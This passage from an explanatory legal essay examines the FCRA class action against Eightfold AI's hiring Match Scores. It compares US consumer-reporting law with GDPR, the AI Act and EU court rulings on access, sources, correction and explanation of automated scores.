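Eightfold's software has features of both a background-check service and a tool that an employer runs itself. On 20 January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed a proposed class action against the company in a California state court. They argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and has ignored its duties as one.

Companies including Microsoft and PayPal use Eightfold to handle applications. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal, through a web address that included Eightfold's name. Bhaumik applied to Microsoft earlier that year for a job on its "Responsible AI" work and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview for any job they applied for through Eightfold.

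The software gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of half a point, for a particular job. According to the complaint, which draws on a post by an Eightfold engineer, it does this in three steps:

1. A language model compares the applicant's CV with the job description.
2. The software works out features such as how far the applicant's skills overlap with the job's, whether the seniority fits, and how closely the applicant resembles people who have done well in the job.
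3. A model combines these features into a score, based on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

The two sides disagree about what else goes into Eightfold's reports. The complaint alleges that the company collects social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and that applicants can't see or correct the reports. It also says the company's privacy policy names LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources for candidate profiles. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that applicants allegedly get labels such as "team player" or "introvert".

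Eightfold told Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*, that it uses data that candidates share intentionally or its customers provide. It said, "we do not scrape social media and the like". The company also says candidates can view their data and correct errors (HR Brew, 2026).

Neither woman identifies a false statement in her profile, since both say nobody has shown it to them. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler told the New York Times, as quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026). The federal claims are about procedure, mainly that Eightfold supplied reports without first getting employers to certify that they would notify applicants and let them dispute errors. A court could therefore rule for Kistler and Bhaumik without learning whether their scores were fair.

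Their legal argument goes as follows:

1. Eightfold is paid to assemble and evaluate information about applicants.
2. The resulting scores and profiles bear on applicants' personal characteristics, and employers use them to decide whom to hire.
3. Eightfold supplies them to employers, who are third parties.
4. Eightfold is therefore a consumer reporting agency, and its scores and profiles are consumer reports.

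Eightfold mainly disputes the first and third premises. In its April motion to dismiss, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argued that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use. On this view, an employer using Eightfold is evaluating its own applicants with a tool it has bought. In its July reply brief, reported in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold added that it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports.

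Polenberg, a business trial lawyer, defends a similar position in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He sensibly proposes that courts ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. He also argues that the software company doesn't choose to assess anyone, because a model only responds when someone activates it. That argument is weaker, because a credit bureau also usually sends a report only when a bank or landlord asks for one, and nobody thinks that makes the bank or landlord its author.

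National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) raises another possible defence, the Act's exemption for reports that contain only "transactions or experiences" between the consumer and the company making the report. This could protect an employer that passed on its own record of an applicant's earlier interviews, but it seems unlikely to cover information from LinkedIn or another employer.

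The FCRA can cover a score even if the score is a prediction. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that courts have long applied the Act to reports containing opinions and information about reputation, and sometimes to predictive reports. But the firm thinks courts could treat the hiring software as an internal scoring tool if most of its data comes from the employer or if it works as part of the employer's system.

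The source of the data therefore matters a great deal, but the judge may not settle where it came from yet. On a motion to dismiss, a US court generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would break the law. Eightfold's denial that it scrapes social media matters little at this stage, but the court could dismiss the federal claim if it accepts Eightfold's reading of the statute. The July brief is the latest filing reported. On 1 October, Mills still treated the question as undecided, so there is no ruling yet on whether a match score is a consumer report.

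The choice of court could also matter. Eightfold had the case moved to a federal court in San Francisco, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026). Since the TransUnion decision, people suing for damages in federal court have had to show concrete harm, which is difficult for applicants who have never seen their reports. If the judge decided that Kistler and Bhaumik couldn't show it, the case would normally return to state court. In August, Fliegel and Simons's *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (2026) reported that California's appeal courts disagree on whether FCRA plaintiffs need a concrete injury in state court.

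### The withdrawn guidance

The complaint relies partly on a 2024 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on background dossiers and algorithmic scores for employment. Under the circular's broad reading, a company that sells scores to employers could be assembling or evaluating information if it uses data from anywhere other than the employer receiving the report, including public sources and its other customers. A company that collects people's data to train an algorithm for scoring workers could be too.

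The Bureau rescinded the circular in May 2025. The complaint, filed eight months later, quotes it at length without mentioning the rescission. The plaintiffs can still argue that the circular's reading of the Act is correct, since withdrawing it didn't change the Act's definitions. But they can't tell the judge that the Bureau still agrees with them, and a vendor deciding whether to comply now has less reason to fear that the Bureau will enforce that reading.

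If the plaintiffs win, Eightfold could owe $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation of the federal Act, plus punitive damages. California's law on investigative reports sets a minimum of $10,000. Employers would also have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them, but Eightfold might still not have to disclose scores when applicants asked for their files, because of the exception for "risk scores or predictors". An applicant who learned that she scored 2.5 still wouldn't know what to correct. Pauline Kim, an employment law professor quoted by Kulp, expects that even a successful case would bring "only limited transparency".

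### What EU law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to whoever decides why and how to use personal data. It covers both the vendor that compiles a dossier on Weber and an employer that runs the search itself. An employer that collects information about her from sources other than Weber herself must normally tell her within a month and say where the information came from.

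Weber can also ask for a copy of her data and, under Article 15, for "any available information as to their source". Because this covers only available information, an organisation that never recorded which page a claim came from may have no source to give her.

Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If Weber shows that the fine belongs to another person, she can have the claim corrected without undue delay. She can also require the employer or vendor to stop using the claim for most purposes while it checks her objection. This could help her more than a correction a month later, if she hears about the dossier in time. Whoever corrects the claim must also tell everyone who received it, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

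| What Weber wants | US, dossier from a covered vendor | US, employer's own search | EU, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know about it | Notice and written permission first | Nothing under the FCRA | Notice, normally within a month |
| To see it before a rejection | A copy, if the decision is about a job | Nothing under the FCRA | A copy on request, but no general rule that the decision must wait |
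| To learn the sources | Yes, with an exception for some interviews | Nothing under the FCRA | Any available information |
| To correct a claim | Investigation, usually within 30 days | Nothing under the FCRA | Correction without undue delay, and a pause on most uses during the check |
| To reach earlier recipients | Employers from the past two years, if she asks | Nothing under the FCRA | All recipients, where feasible |

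Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a score or other decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. If the basis is consent or a contract, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided how the EU's rules on automated decisions apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA gave the person the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the details and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant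 could be left with nobody to ask, because the bank could say it didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

Eightfold similarly argues, as its main defence, that the employer does the evaluating. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that this defence would be weaker in Europe, at least for a company whose customers reject low-ranked applicants without reading their applications. If a recruiter really weighed the score alongside the rest of the application, Article 22 might not apply.

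The court went further in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. One acceptable way might be to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

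Under that ruling, a vendor might tell Weber that her score would have been 85 instead of 72 without the late filing. She could then check whether the filing was late and whether it was hers. But the explanation would be useful only if the vendor also told her where the information about the filing came from.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of many high-risk systems, including those for hiring. The right applies even if a human makes the final decision. The person can ask the organisation that used the system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An employer could satisfy this by telling Weber that an AI-written dossier reported a fine and that the fine counted against her. Article 86 doesn't require a source for each claim, so she would have to use the GDPR to get the notice.

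The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The European Commission's proposed delay wouldn't directly change that date, but it would postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, so Article 86 might have no clearly defined systems to apply to until December 2027.

### Police, immigration and security files

These rights are weakest in policing and national security, where a false claim can do the most damage. The FCRA doesn't cover a police force that compiles its own intelligence. EU police forces follow a separate directive, which also lets people see their data and where it came from, but governments can restrict that access to protect investigations or public security. Someone who can't see their file can ask the data protection authority to check it. The directive also requires police to separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible, much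 as Directive 203 does for American intelligence analysts. The GDPR, the police directive and the AI Act don't cover national security.

In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 gives people access to many federal records, but it mainly protects citizens and permanent residents, and it lets law-enforcement agencies exempt many of their files. A person whose address appears in ELITE may therefore have no practical way to learn that it is there or to report that they moved out years ago. Britain allows officials to withhold data from someone if disclosing it would be likely to harm immigration control, so an asylum applicant might not get the AI summary of their own interview, even though they are the person most likely to notice a wrong date in it.

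There is a good reason to keep some of this secret. A suspect who learns that police are watching a house will stop using it. But the reason usually weakens with time, and it is much weaker for a claim that has already led to an arrest, a ban or a refusal than for one that police are still investigating.

Data protection rights belong to people whom the data identifies, so they may not help someone whom a dossier describes only as part of a group. The West Midlands report accused Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters in general. A supporter it didn't name would have had no personal data in it to correct, even though the report helped to keep them out of the ground.

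### Sources that someone wants to keep secret

Vendors also have reasons to keep things from the subject. They may want to protect anonymous informants, or to keep a scoring method secret so that rivals don't copy it and applicants don't rewrite their CVs to suit it.

Trade secrecy justifies withholding less information than vendors might like. To challenge the fine, Weber needs the claim, the regulator's notice and the details the vendor used to match the notice to her. The vendor didn't invent any of these. The weights behind a score may be a trade secret, but the facts about her that went into it aren't. She can correct her start date at Norvik without seeing the formula or gaming the system.

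When the trade secret and the explanation do overlap, the vendor shouldn't decide what the subject sees. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice required companies to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. The Court also rejected a national rule that refused access by default when a trade secret was involved. This seems the right approach, though it is slow and few rejected applicants will go to court over one job.

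Informants deserve more protection, because they could lose a job or be in danger if exposed. Under the FCRA, an agency that interviews a subject's friends, neighbours or associates for a report doesn't have to name them when she asks for her file, although she can get their names through the court if she sues. In return, the agency may not report damaging information from such an interview unless it has tried to confirm it with someone who has independent, direct knowledge, or the person interviewed was the best possible source. A similar rule would be useful for AI agents that find accusations in anonymous posts.

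An employer can disclose an accusation without naming the informant. If the dossier alleges that Weber approved payments to her brother's firm in March 2018, she can produce the board minutes without knowing who accused her. She can't do that if the dossier mentions only "concerns about her integrity". The employer should give her the specific accusation or leave it out of the decision.

Disclosing a file can also expose people who never spoke to the vendor. If the agent has mixed up two Anna Webers, the file the candidate asks for may contain the other woman's address, debts and court judgment. The vendor should black out those details before sending the file, but leave enough of the regulator's notice for the candidate to show that the notice isn't about her.
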